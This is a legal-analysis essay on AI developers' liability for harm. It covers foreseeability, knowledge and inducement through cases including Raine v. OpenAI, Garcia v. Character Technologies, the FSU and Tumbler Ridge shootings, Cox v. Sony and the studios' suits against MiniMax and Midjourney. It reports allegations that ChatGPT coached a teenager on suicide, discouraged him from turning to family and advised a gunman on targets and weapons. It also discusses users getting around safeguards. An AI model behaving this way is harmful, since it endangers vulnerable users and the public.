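How much this matters depends on how a legal system divides damages. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla, which the jury found 33% at fault, was not responsible for the other two-thirds. Under the EU directive, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party was also at fault. A bystander in Benavides Leon's position could recover the whole loss from the maker, which would then have to seek the driver's share from the driver. A loose description of the harm is therefore riskier for a defendant in the EU, at least if the product was defective.

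A sensible limit is to describe the misuse just specifically enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "drivers will switch on Autopilot on roads with cross traffic and stop watching" suggests blocking it on those roads, while "drivers will be careless" is too vague to suggest any precaution. This fits the Restatement's rule, which already requires a reasonable alternative design. By the same test, an advert that shows a particular kind of user in a particular setting is good evidence because, unlike a slogan about intelligence or freedom, it helps to identify both the misuse and the precaution.

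### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid and came to treat it as a close confidant. The parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from relying on his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They bring strict liability and negligence claims over design and warnings, and claims for unfair competition, wrongful death and Adam's own losses before he died.

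The complaint calls the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". The parents point to ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike warmth and its tendency to agree with the user. They rely on these features because adverts alone would do little to show that the death was foreseeable. Adam first came to ChatGPT for homework help, and his months of conversation about suicide are easier to foresee from that use if the design encouraged users to confide. The parents also allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as having safety filters, but this bears mainly on what families expected and on whether OpenAI misled them.

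In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It relied on its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Users also agree not to treat its output as a sole source of truth. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

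OpenAI's plea lists together several things that the law treats separately. A breach of the terms is good evidence that OpenAI did not intend the use, but poor evidence that it could not have foreseen it, because a company that prohibits self-harm has evidently considered that users might attempt it. The rule on parental consent has a similar weakness if, as the parents allege, OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages. The 100 referrals are more useful to OpenAI, since they suggest that it took a precaution that Adam ignored. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger while the conversations continued, which is a separate question from what people at OpenAI knew.

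Causation may be OpenAI's stronger ground. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, and Tyson & Mendes expected the company to make that argument. The parents reply that ChatGPT actively coached their son, and they cite the California statute that makes it a crime to aid or encourage a suicide. Defence lawyers also think comparative fault could be argued, which would reduce an award without defeating the claim. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists comparative fault alongside misuse, and mentions circumventing safeguards as conduct that could limit or bar liability.

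An answer, like a complaint, is only one side's account. The court had not decided duty, defect or causation when Arnold & Porter wrote in February 2026.

### Alder's advert against its terms

Alder advertises that its assistant "never says no", while its terms bar children under 13 and prohibit all medical use. Suppose a 15-year-old with depression asks the assistant about misusing her medication. It answers, and she is badly hurt.

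The terms allowed users of her age but not her question, so Alder can fairly say that it did not intend this use. Alder will find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the use. The advert doesn't mention medicine, but it invites requests of every kind and promises that the assistant will comply. The terms also count against Alder, because companies seldom prohibit uses they haven't thought of. Alder could reply that lawyers copy such clauses from one contract to the next. That is often true, and it weakens the inference but doesn't remove it.

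Under the Restatement, her lawyers would propose that the assistant refuse such questions and offer a helpline. That seems a reasonable and fairly cheap alternative design, so a court is unlikely to treat her question as the same kind of misuse as climbing on the back of a chair. Alder's superseding-cause defence would fail for much the same reason. It would have a better chance against an adult who spent hours using tricks to get past the assistant's safeguards, although a company that advertises an assistant that never refuses more or less invites such attempts.

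The consumer-expectations test could, oddly, let Alder's slogan count in its favor. Tesla's marketing raised consumers' expectations by making its cars sound safer than they were. Alder's slogan arguably lowers them, since a customer who has heard that the assistant never refuses can hardly be surprised when it doesn't refuse. Her lawyers would answer that no ordinary consumer takes the slogan to cover questions like hers. They would still do better to rely on the alternative design, and to use the advert mainly to show that Alder should have expected the question.

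In the case of an 11-year-old who lied about her age, where Alder ran the advert matters more than what it said. If Alder ran it in children's games, the age limit would do little to show that her use was unforeseeable. The advert would barely help her family if it ran only in business magazines, and they would need evidence that children were using the assistant anyway.

The slogan alone would not make the assistant a medical device in the United States, because it promotes no medical purpose. The chief executive's remark that teenagers use the assistant as a therapist, statement (b), would interest the Food and Drug Administration more, though it describes what teenagers do without recommending it. In Europe, if Alder released the assistant after 9 December 2026, a court would weigh the advert as part of the product's presentation and consider teenagers' foreseeable behaviour. Alder's ban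 on medical use would not excuse an assistant that was otherwise defective.

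## Knowledge of harm

Lawyers for the injured 15-year-old could win a negligence claim against Alder without proving that anyone there knew of the danger. Other claims require proof of what people at the company knew, and punitive damages usually require proof that they knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. A statement that meets one of these standards can fall well short of another.

### Grades of knowledge

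Suppose Alder's assistant sometimes encourages users with eating disorders to skip meals. If nobody at Alder noticed, but ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, Alder has constructive knowledge. If a tester saw it happen, Alder has actual knowledge, since the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. A manager who heard rumours of the problem and cancelled the tests to avoid getting results is wilfully blind. Executives who read the tester's report, understood that users could die and launched anyway to meet a deadline acted in conscious disregard of users' safety.

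Courts often accept wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, but they define it narrowly. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that never thought of testing for eating disorders is not wilfully blind, though it may well be negligent.

Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence and failure to warn. In strict-liability claims over warnings, California and Florida courts ask whether the danger was known or knowable in light of the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer may therefore have to warn of a danger described in a journal that none of its staff had read.

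Aiding and abetting means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong, so a claim normally requires that the defendant actually knew of that wrong.

Punitive damages have the strictest requirements. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

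*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) is the classic Californian example. A 13-year-old boy was severely burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and its fuel tank caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that senior managers knew of cheap fixes and went ahead without them. An appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because of how the managers responded to the test results. The tests alone would hardly have justified the award, since carmakers run crash tests to find weaknesses.

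### General and specific knowledge

A shop that sells kitchen knives has general knowledge that a few of its customers will hurt someone, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it liable. Its position changes if a customer at the till says he is going to stab his brother, because the shop then has specific knowledge that this customer is about to hurt someone.

General knowledge of harm is usually enough for claims about design or warnings, because a company makes those decisions for all its users. Plaintiffs tend to need specific knowledge when they argue that a company should have stopped a particular person or called the police. American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between psychotherapists and patients, and held that a therapist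 whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It is unsettled whether a company has a similar duty when users confide similar things to its chatbot.

Specific knowledge was also missing in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the leading modern case on aiding and abetting. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They said the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting and raising money on their services, and had done too little about it. The Supreme Court assumed this was true but unanimously rejected the claim, because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and the relatives had not alleged that the attackers used those services to plan this attack. The justices looked for conscious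 and culpable participation in the wrong. They also held that the weaker the proof of either knowledge or assistance, the stronger the proof of the other must be.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that shows how far allegations about knowledge can advance a lawsuit at an early stage. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell Setzer no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. His mother conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and Conway found that she cited no authority for the claim that control over the app could substitute for custody.

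But Florida also recognises a duty when someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and that person is in a position to control the risk. Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants were aware of the app's inherent risks. She held that they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing the app. This is general knowledge, since the duty did not depend on anyone at the company having heard of Sewell. The duty required only that the risk was foreseeable, but a company that already knew about a risk can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

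In her failure-to-warn claim, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown a habit of reading warnings, and Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring that showing at this stage. But under Florida law, a warning claim fails if the plaintiff ignored the label or already knew the risk. A developer's published warnings can therefore protect it against a plaintiff who had read them.

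Conway held the claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI to a much higher standard. She required actual knowledge and wrote that negligence or recklessness in not knowing "will not suffice". A bank that disregards red flags on a customer's account does not have actual knowledge of the customer's fraud. But a plaintiff can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, and Conway relied on a case in which a Wells Fargo investigator had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening.

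Garcia alleged that in 2021 Character.AI's founders, then engineers at Google, wanted to release LaMDA, a conversational language model, to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", and Garcia alleged that the founders later built Character.AI on that model. Conway thought these allegations showed more than ignored red flags and, if true, could support a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

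The inference that Google had actual knowledge is generous. The Wells Fargo investigator had examined the accounts that the fraudster used, whereas Google's staff had studied Google's own model before Character.AI released anything. To explain the staff's concern, the complaint quotes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a published academic paper about language models in general. The law professor Eric Goldman adds, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the problem since 2021. He argues that the inference would fail if Google believed that somebody had dealt with the problem.

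Conway distinguished *Taamneh* by the kind of help the defendant gave. Twitter offered its services to the general public and had not customised them for Islamic State. According to the complaint, Google supplied computing infrastructure and specialised chips that only highly sophisticated customers could obtain, and customised them for Character.AI. Goldman commented that the facts on this point, too, could look quite different at summary judgment.

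The judge did not discuss how specific Google's knowledge had to be, and on Garcia's theory she hardly needed to. The wrong Google allegedly assisted was the distribution of a defective app, so anyone who knew about the defect and the distribution knew about the wrong. In *Taamneh* the wrong was a massacre, so general knowledge about the killers' organisation was not enough. Plaintiffs can therefore prove knowledge more easily if they can describe the wrong as selling a defective product rather than as a user's crime.

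Conway accepted the factual allegations as true, as a judge must on a motion to dismiss. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the other claims were never tested. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case after the January settlement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, or to reopen the case for good cause. Conway's order does not bind other courts, though plaintiffs' lawyers can cite it as one judge's view of what a complaint must contain.

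### The Florida State University shooting

The shooting cases against OpenAI are closer to *Taamneh*, because a user committed the crime. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), adding that it had happened before. Taken literally, she alleges only general knowledge there. In her complaint, she is more specific about what OpenAI should have done, alleging that ChatGPT needed guardrails to let someone know that police might have to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

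Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on when and where he would find the most victims and on his choice of gun and ammunition. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

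OpenAI has a strong answer to a claim of actual knowledge if no employee saw the conversations before the attack. Its computers processed every word, but a company normally knows things through its people, so the contents of an unread log look more like something OpenAI could have known than something it did know. The plan may also have been hard to recognise, because many people ask when a student union is busy or how a pistol works, and the questions look sinister mainly in combination. Joshi's better case is probably negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have had a system that detected the combination and passed it to a person. She would then have to show that the warning would have come in time, which is difficult for any question the gunman asked only minutes before he fired.

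Joshi replies that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She is answering a separate defence, that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, and winning the point would not show what OpenAI knew. Conway's order helps her a little, since Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August 2026, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

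Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT, separately from the state's civil suit, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A prosecutor would face a much harder task than Joshi, because guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, under Florida law, someone who helps with a crime is generally guilty of it only if they intended it to happen. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged anything illegal.

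### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI had reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account months before she killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days later. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not call the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching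 banned users who came back, but says it found this account only after her name became public.

Other accounts suggest more disagreement inside the company. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Complaints filed by plaintiffs including victims' families and survivors allege that a specialised safety team found that she "posed a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people", Legal Newsline reported. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations that the team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it, allegedly because one warning would set a precedent for others.

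Both sides agree that OpenAI saw the account, banned it and stayed silent, but they disagree about what the reviewers concluded. If OpenAI is right, it knew that a particular user had written disturbing things but did not know of a plan. The dispute is then about negligence, specifically whether a threshold of credible and imminent planning was reasonable. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI had actual knowledge that a particular person was dangerous, and leaders who kept quiet to avoid a precedent would come close to conscious disregard. The plaintiffs are seeking punitive damages, according to MobileSyrup. They also allege that Altman and Lehane approve decisions about referrals to the police, which could satisfy California's requirement for such damages that senior people were responsible, if California law applies.

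Even in the plaintiffs' version, eight months separate what OpenAI's staff knew in June 2025 from the shooting in February 2026. The staff may have known that Van Rootselaar was a threat without knowing when or where she would attack. OpenAI's lawyers can also ask whether calling the police that summer would have prevented the shooting.

Rule 407 may limit the damage from OpenAI's later statements. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The rule would exclude the change in criteria as proof of negligence if OpenAI made it after the shooting. But O'Leary also wrote that the company began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the change came before the attack. If so, the plaintiffs could use that part as evidence, and could ask why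 OpenAI did not re-examine the accounts it had already banned under the old criteria.

In his letter to the town, which Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) printed in full, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". This confirms what OpenAI had already admitted, but it doesn't show what the reviewers believed. The letter's use as evidence may also depend on where the case goes ahead. Under British Columbia's Apology Act, a court can't treat an apology as an admission of fault, while the federal rules in the United States contain no general protection of this kind. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the cases raise questions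 of local law and policy. The province disagrees and has filed its own suit in California.

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Those responses may give the plaintiffs a better theory than the failure to call the police. If the product responded badly to a troubled teenager, they can argue that its design was defective, and for that they need only show that OpenAI could expect such users. To show what the reviewers thought, the plaintiffs will need internal messages, because the logs contain only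 what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote.

The cases also put pressure on developers to report more people. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prefers transparency about how companies handle such accounts. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objects that companies now decide whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they are wrong. Courts face the further difficulty that, if human review gives a company specific knowledge, developers have a reason to review fewer conversations. Wilful blindness would cover only developers that deliberately avoided learning something they already suspected. Negligence would have to cover the others by treating a reasonable amount of monitoring as part of ordinary care.

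### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. Altman said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

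OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company, working with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses by 65–80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses meeting OpenAI's standard on suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%.

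A family whose son died in 2026 after long conversations with ChatGPT would present all this as evidence that OpenAI had notice. They would argue that OpenAI could not call his conversations unforeseeable when it had counted more than a million people like him each week. The 23% failure rate is more useful to them than the 0.15% figure because it concerns how ChatGPT behaved, and the improvement in that rate suggests that a safer design was possible. The 0.15% describes ChatGPT's users, and people in despair use every popular service. American surveys find that about one adult in twenty has seriously considered suicide in the past year.

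OpenAI would present the same figures as proof of care, because it looked for the problem, consulted experts, measured its failures and cut them by more than half within a single update. Using such figures as evidence against developers may discourage candour, since a company that had measured nothing would have no embarrassing numbers to explain. OpenAI could add that its tests exaggerate the problem. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that it built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million therefore does not give a weekly number of dangerous replies.

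Both arguments can be right, because negligence depends on what a company does once it has notice. For deaths after October 2025, the figures are strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. They are also decent evidence of care, though much depends on how long the company had known about the 23% and whether it kept the older model available while it worked on the new one. They don't prove a defect unless the family can show that their son's conversation went wrong in the way the tests measured. For Adam Raine's parents, whose son died six months before publication, the figures are much weaker evidence of notice, and Rule 407 probably prevents them from using the improvement to prove a defect.

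### Alder's 2%

Alder's system card, statement (c), reports that the assistant fails 2% of self-harm tests. This is a failure rate, so it is closer in kind to OpenAI's 9% figure than to its 0.15% figure. For harm after publication, it easily satisfies the knowledge element of negligence and failure to warn if the tests covered the kind of question the 15-year-old asked about her medication. But publishing the number doesn't necessarily satisfy the duty to warn, because Alder wrote the card for researchers and few teenagers or parents will open it.

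The card can't show specific knowledge, because a percentage doesn't identify any particular user. If the girl's lawyers argue that Alder should have stepped in to help her, they need her conversation logs and a record of who at Alder had seen them. If a user attacked somebody else, a self-harm score would be almost irrelevant, for the reason Judge Seeborg gave about the two kinds of risk.

Her lawyers might also sue the company that supplies Alder's computing, as Garcia sued Google. Under Conway's reasoning, a supplier that had tailored its services to Alder and read the card might have actual knowledge of a defective product. The supplier could reply that an assistant that passes 98% of difficult tests isn't obviously defective. That seems a better defence than Google had, since Google had allegedly refused to release its own model on safety grounds.

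The 2% failure rate alone would not justify punitive damages. If Alder has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them are in crisis, that is 1,500 people a week, and a 2% failure rate in real conversations would mean about 30 bad outcomes a week. Alder would rightly object that test scores don't transfer so neatly to real use. A jury would still want to know whether anyone at Alder had done this calculation before the launch, and what they did next. If the email asking for a delay, statement (f), said that two more weeks of work would halve the failures, and the chief executive refused in order to launch before a competitor, Alder would look much more like Ford.

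## Intent and inducement

Some legal rules require the plaintiff to show that Alder wanted someone to misuse the assistant, and even full proof of what its staff knew would not show that. Inducement means actively encouraging others to use a product unlawfully, through advertising or other clear steps. A company does not induce abuse merely by selling a product it expects a few customers to abuse.

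Companies rarely write down that they hope their customers will break the law, so judges and juries infer intent from conduct, such as whom a company advertised to, what it showed them and which safeguards it left out. Advertising is the classic proof because sellers use it to tell buyers what to do with a product. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold it to exhibitors. The Supreme Court held the company liable for their screenings because it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" that use.

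*Kalem* was a copyright case, and American courts have developed the rules on inducement most fully in copyright law. When one party is liable for inducing another's infringement, the courts call this contributory liability.

### Sony and Grokster

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Most customers recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful, and merely selling a product with substantial lawful uses doesn't make the seller liable. Sony's adverts had urged people to record their favourite shows and "build a library", but neither use necessarily infringed copyright.

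Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from one another's computers. A statistician working for the studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The lower courts thought *Sony* protected the two companies because their software had lawful uses and they could not see which files people were copying. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Writing for the Court, Justice David Souter explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming intent from the nature of the product. Courts may still consider other evidence of intent.

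Souter found three facts especially telling. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for infringement that was losing in court. Neither had tried to develop a filter or any other way to reduce infringement. Both made their money by showing users adverts, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

These facts did not carry equal weight. Souter wrote that the business model alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent, and in a footnote he ruled out liability based merely on a failure to prevent infringement. Those two facts became evidence of intent when read alongside the pursuit of Napster's users. StreamCast had drafted an advert that mentioned Napster's possible closure and included the line "What will you do to get around it?" Its chief technology officer had said the goal was "to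 get in trouble with the law and get sued" because that was the best way to get into the news.

Souter thought it hardly mattered whether StreamCast had published the draft. An inducing message counts mainly as proof, in the defendant's own words, of an unlawful purpose, and a rejected slogan or a pitch to advertisers can prove that as well as a broadcast can. The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts without itself holding the companies liable. Grokster then settled, and a judge held StreamCast liable in 2006.

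### Cox v. Sony

Lower courts had long applied a looser test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Record companies relied on that test when they sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, their contractor had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

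On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the finding of contributory liability against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeal courts had used for more than 50 years.

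The record companies also had messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to keep the revenue. Thomas mentioned these messages but gave them no weight. They described a company that didn't much care what its customers did, whereas StreamCast's emails had described a plan to win customers who wanted to infringe. Cox had also sent warnings and suspended accounts, and its contract prohibited infringement.

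Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability too much. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which courts can sometimes infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even without wanting the shooting. Cox lacked such knowledge because an infringement notice identified only a connection, and the pirate might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She also warned that under the majority's rule an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says that a rival provider cut him off for years of piracy.

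Cox would have won under either approach, but an AI developer might not. A developer that runs its own service normally has each request and the account it came from, so it largely has the information Cox lacked. If a user asked an image generator for the same film character 500 times and put the results on T-shirts, Sotomayor's approach would let a jury consider what the developer understood from that. Under the majority's rule, the plaintiff would need other evidence.

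Evidence of intent to induce infringement usually comes from promotional material. Under the ruling Mann discusses in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, complaint letters no longer prove contributory infringement, however many there are, while a single advert may allow a claim to proceed. The ruling applies only to copyright, but defendants in other fields will probably borrow its reasoning. Mann expects it to come up in disputes over AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

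### The studios against MiniMax and Midjourney

Before *Cox*, a chief executive's boast could be enough for an inducement claim to survive the early stage of a lawsuit. In 2024 a California judge let artists pursue such a claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion (Loeb & Loeb, *Andersen v. Stability*, 2024). The artists relied on a remark by the company's chief executive that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. After *Cox*, Stability would have a better argument that it encouraged nobody to infringe, because the remark describes what the product can do.

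The claim against MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is stronger. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025 over Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos on request. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes a campaign that called the service a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Adverts on TikTok, Instagram and WeChat featured AI-generated versions of the studios' superheroes, and the company paid Instagram users to show off similar images. It continued after the studios complained in writing.

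*AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Nanonoble, a Singapore company that is also a defendant, argued within weeks of *Cox* that the contributory claim had to fail. In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the claim. He accepted that targeted advertising of this kind, if the studios prove it, is an affirmative step to induce infringement. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

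The superheroes in the advert are much stronger evidence than the slogan, because customers who see the unlawful result in an advert learn that they can have it too. The slogan would prove little by itself, since people can also make original films in a pocket studio.

The evidence against Midjourney is less direct. Disney and Universal's complaint, filed in June 2025, alleges that the company uses infringing images to promote its service and attract subscribers. It also describes the Explore page, where Midjourney displays pictures made by subscribers, many allegedly of the studios' characters. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* lists further allegations that resemble the supporting facts in *Grokster*: that Midjourney's filters block nudity and political propaganda but not copyrighted characters, and that subscriptions are its only source of income.

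The studios also quote a remark by Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, that the company "pulls off all the data it can." This concerns the images Midjourney copied for training, so it supports the claim that the company itself infringed, not the claim that it induced its users to infringe. Holz's remark that a famous character designer uses the product suggests a market of professional artists, which is very different from the Napster users StreamCast pursued.

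In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim, relying on *Cox*. It argued that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, as Mealey's reported in *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims of intentional promotion, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In its final brief, Midjourney said the studios were blaming it for what third parties had done, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

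Much may depend on how pictures reach the Explore page. If Midjourney's staff pick them, a page full of Disney characters is close to an advert. If software puts up whatever subscribers have recently made, Midjourney can more plausibly say that the page reflects its users' tastes. Discovery could settle this. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Draft adverts and emails about them would help the studios more than this data in proving inducement.

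The studios' main claim is that Midjourney infringes directly, which requires no proof of intent. The claim rests on the fact that Midjourney's own computers make the picture, whereas a photocopier's owner operates the machine. The complaint gives an example in which someone typed only "Superhero fight scene" and received an image of Spider-Man. It is hard to call that the subscriber's infringement if the subscriber never asked for the character. This helps the direct claim but rather weakens the inducement claim.

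### Other AI developers after Cox

Plaintiffs who lack adverts as evidence have mostly dropped their claims about users' infringement. *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* dropped claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), the judge then refused to let the newspapers add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for the amendment. This procedural ruling leaves open whether the theories would have succeeded. AI Musicpreneur reported that music publishers suing Anthropic also dropped claims about its users' infringement, including one for vicarious liability. That doctrine covers a company that profits from infringement it could have stopped, and the Supreme Court had not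 considered it in *Cox*.

The other route to liability, a service tailored to infringement, looked almost impossible to prove against a general-purpose AI system. Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA avoided this problem by targeting specific scripts in its toolkit for building language models. They allege that the scripts were meant to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge let the claim proceed in May 2026 because, on the facts alleged, the scripts had no lawful use, whatever the rest of the toolkit was for. If other courts follow, developers will have to defend each feature separately.

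Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a ruling against Twitter, now X, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices from a photographer. The judge distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage piracy. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction can't be enough, and an appeal court may well disagree. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) gives developers more predictable advice, which is that the defence is strongest for a company that does not market, design or otherwise steer its tool towards infringement.

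### "Nudify" apps and Grok

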